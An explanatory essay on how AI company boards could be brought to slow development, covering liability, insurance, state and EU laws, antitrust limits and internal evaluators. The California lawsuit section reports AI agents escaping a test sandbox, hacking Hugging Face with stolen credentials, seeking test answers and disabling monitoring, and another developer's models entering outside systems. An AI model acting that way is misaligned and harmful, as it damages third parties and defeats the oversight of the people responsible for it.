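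Directors might also hesitate because nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic. OpenAI's directors could cite a break-in and bad test results, whereas Anthropic's management was asking for time to meet a higher standard. An ordinary board might have asked management to improve security while training went ahead, especially if the company was close to missing a profit forecast. The finance executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues were much less willing to make a worthwhile investment in that situation.

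An ordinary board would therefore probably have accepted a six-week delay if the company had enough cash and management had presented the delay mainly as protection against theft. It would have been less likely to agree to an open-ended pause in releasing new models, because sales depend so heavily on recent ones. It would have been very hard to persuade shareholders who could replace the directors to accept a one-year delay. Anthropic's founders could outvote such shareholders, but so far they have not had to, because the share price rose.

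## What could make slower development acceptable to a board?

Governments can make a board more willing to slow down by charging the company for the harm it causes, or by holding its rivals to the same pace. A company can also change which people hear about dangers and what those people gain by acting on the information. A rule that binds every developer would probably have the most effect, but no American or European law yet limits how fast a company may develop AI.

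### Making the company pay for harm

Liability law makes a company pay damages to the people it harms. If an AI developer had to pay for every accident, the harm would no longer be an externality, and the board would have a financial reason to prevent it.

But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company worth $1 trillion is fully liable for any harm it causes. A safeguard against an accident and a safeguard against a disaster cost $3 billion each, and the company can buy either or both.

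| | Accident | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $500 billion | $20 trillion |
| Chance that the safeguard removes | 1% | 0.1% |
| Value of the safeguard to the public | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Value of the safeguard to the company | $5 billion | $1 billion |

A board that considered only the company's money would protect against the accident but not the disaster, even though preventing the disaster is worth four times as much to the public.

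The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this limit. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have become a disaster, courts would add damages for the disaster the company had risked. The company would then pay while it still had the money. But a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and experts disagree widely about that.

Compulsory insurance could also make a careless company pay in advance, because insurers charge more when they expect larger claims. However, as Nolan reports, Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers have no record of past AI disasters on which to base their prices.

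Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US nuclear reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators pay into a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together cover about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. A shared fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to check how careful its rivals are, but a similar limit on liability would leave the public to bear any losses above it.

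*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes reducing developers' liability in exchange for safety work. Private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A board could then treat safety spending as the price of legal protection. Developers might look for the most lenient certifier, so the proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract them. Even with a strict certifier, a developer would have less reason to do more than the certificate required.

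### California's case against OpenAI

A state can also sue over dangerous conduct before it causes a disaster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for answers to the test.

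California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company on November 16. He accuses them of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor experiments and misleading the public about safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

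OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic, for example, has reported four cases of its models entering other organizations' systems without authorization, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

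Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents, counted once against each of the two defendants, would cost $400,000. If the court counted a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. In an earlier case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

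Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order the company to change its practices. The order could matter more than the money, because it could govern internal tests that customers never see. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the case could take years.

Lawsuits like this may discourage companies from disclosing dangers. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company's lawyers may advise it to disclose less. A legal duty to report incidents reduces this problem, because the company can then face penalties for staying silent.

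### What current laws require

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that include such a duty.

| Law | Main duties for leading AI developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
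| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce large-scale risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. An EU fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion, half the earlier estimate for a six-week delay. But the EU calculates the fine from the previous year's revenue, so a company growing this fast would pay much less. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU, which would probably worry a board more than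 the fine.

None of these laws limits how fast developers can move. California and New York let each developer write most of the safety framework it must follow, which rewards vague promises. The EU sets more of the duties itself, but its law exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains why lawmakers may not want to be more specific. If a rule prescribes an exact test, it is easy to enforce and a board knows what it has to pay for, but the rule can soon go out of date and lead to box-ticking. A broad principle, such as requiring models to be safe, adapts better to new dangers but is harder to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding more specific rules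 over time. This requires regulators who can recognize when a developer has interpreted a principle too weakly. The paper assumes that regulators' expertise is still limited, so it treats building up their capacity as urgent.

The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. It supported an executive order of June 2, 2026, with a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. It had not published the framework by September 9, when policy advocates asked President Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework was secret, outsiders could not check whether a developer was following it.

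Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on speed. Lotz reports that Amodei thinks a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

### Limits for every developer

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the four layers of control it asks companies to set up:

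- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord does not limit the speed of development, so Gan finds that it would not slow the race.

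The accord could still affect boards indirectly. Directors who have read an auditor's warning can't later claim they weren't warned, so shareholders would find it easier to sue them for ignoring it. A company that advertised these controls without having them might also face a deception claim like California's.

Amodei has proposed limiting the speed of development by requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a stronger model before using it to help build the next one. A company that finished a stronger model every six months could not use its newest model for this research for a third to half of the time. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a small version of this.

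Regulators would have to decide which models count as stronger, and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving a model through many small updates. Regulators would also need to see how companies use their models internally. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days.

In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 4 means the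 model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit based on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. This training can make a model better at finding software flaws, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

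Developers may find it harder to agree if they wait. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* describes early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The company expects this to increase competitive pressure among developers and countries.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. A company can slow down on its own, but if several agree to slow down together, their customers may have to wait longer for better products. Such agreements can also hurt the public in other ways. In 1969, for example, the US government sued the leading American carmakers for agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls.

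A safety motive does not necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Courts are more tolerant of joint technical standards, and usually weigh a standard's benefits to competition against the harm.

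Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September 2026. The subscribers object that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down on the day he published it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say this coordination would make their subscriptions less valuable, but accept that each company may slow down independently. Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of an illegal deal than a private promise to delay particular models. Directors still have reason to be careful, because people who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

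AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worries that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

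Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, but many would welcome government guidance. One points out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that reduce competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

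Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favorable letter would reassure a board, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing. A law that required every developer to wait would protect companies much better, because they would be obeying the government instead of making a private agreement.

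### Developers in other countries

A limit shared by American developers would let foreign developers who kept going at full speed catch up. If the American lead over China is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei describes, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of it. The loss could be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and so might slow down too.

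This objection is strong against a pause of several years but weaker against a wait of two or three months. Better protection of model weights would also help keep the lead.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much broader limit. Countries led by the United States and China would stop developing more dangerous AI but keep using today's safe systems. They would track AI chips to check that nobody was secretly training a larger model. If it worked, such an agreement would remove the fear of losing to a foreign rival, but two competing governments would have to accept intrusive inspections.

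### Pay, committees and evaluators inside the company

A board can tie part of executives' pay to safety. Microsoft has done this for cybersecurity since 2024. The economists Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found that large American companies reduced their emissions after linking pay to social and environmental goals. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that about half of the 100 leading companies they studied used such goals, but that outsiders could almost never check whether executives had earned the money.

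A badly chosen target can reward the wrong thing. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because its overall injury statistics were good. An AI developer that paid managers for having few incidents might encourage them to hide some. It would do better to reward them for finishing safeguards on time and reporting bad test results promptly.

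Safety bonuses would have little influence on the richest founders. A bonus of a few million dollars is small compared with the roughly $220 million that, by the earlier estimate, a six-week delay might cost each Anthropic co-founder. Bonuses could matter more to the managers who decide whether a test result reaches the board.

A board committee can also have the power to stop a release, as OpenAI's does under conditions set by the attorneys general, but it must learn of a danger in time to act. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Letting safety staff report directly to the committee would make such warnings harder to suppress.

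Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024 a panel still blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA then limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. The committee may have prevented other failures, but the FAA's limit had the advantage that Boeing's directors could not lift it when they wanted to build faster, as a board can with any limit its own committee sets.

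Embedded outside evaluators, like those Anthropic has begun working with, could tell a committee things that management leaves out. They could also check whether companies are obeying a common limit without showing one company's secrets to another.

Who hires evaluators may affect whether they report problems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Evaluating AI is harder than measuring pollution, but governments could apply the same method by choosing and paying the evaluators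 themselves.
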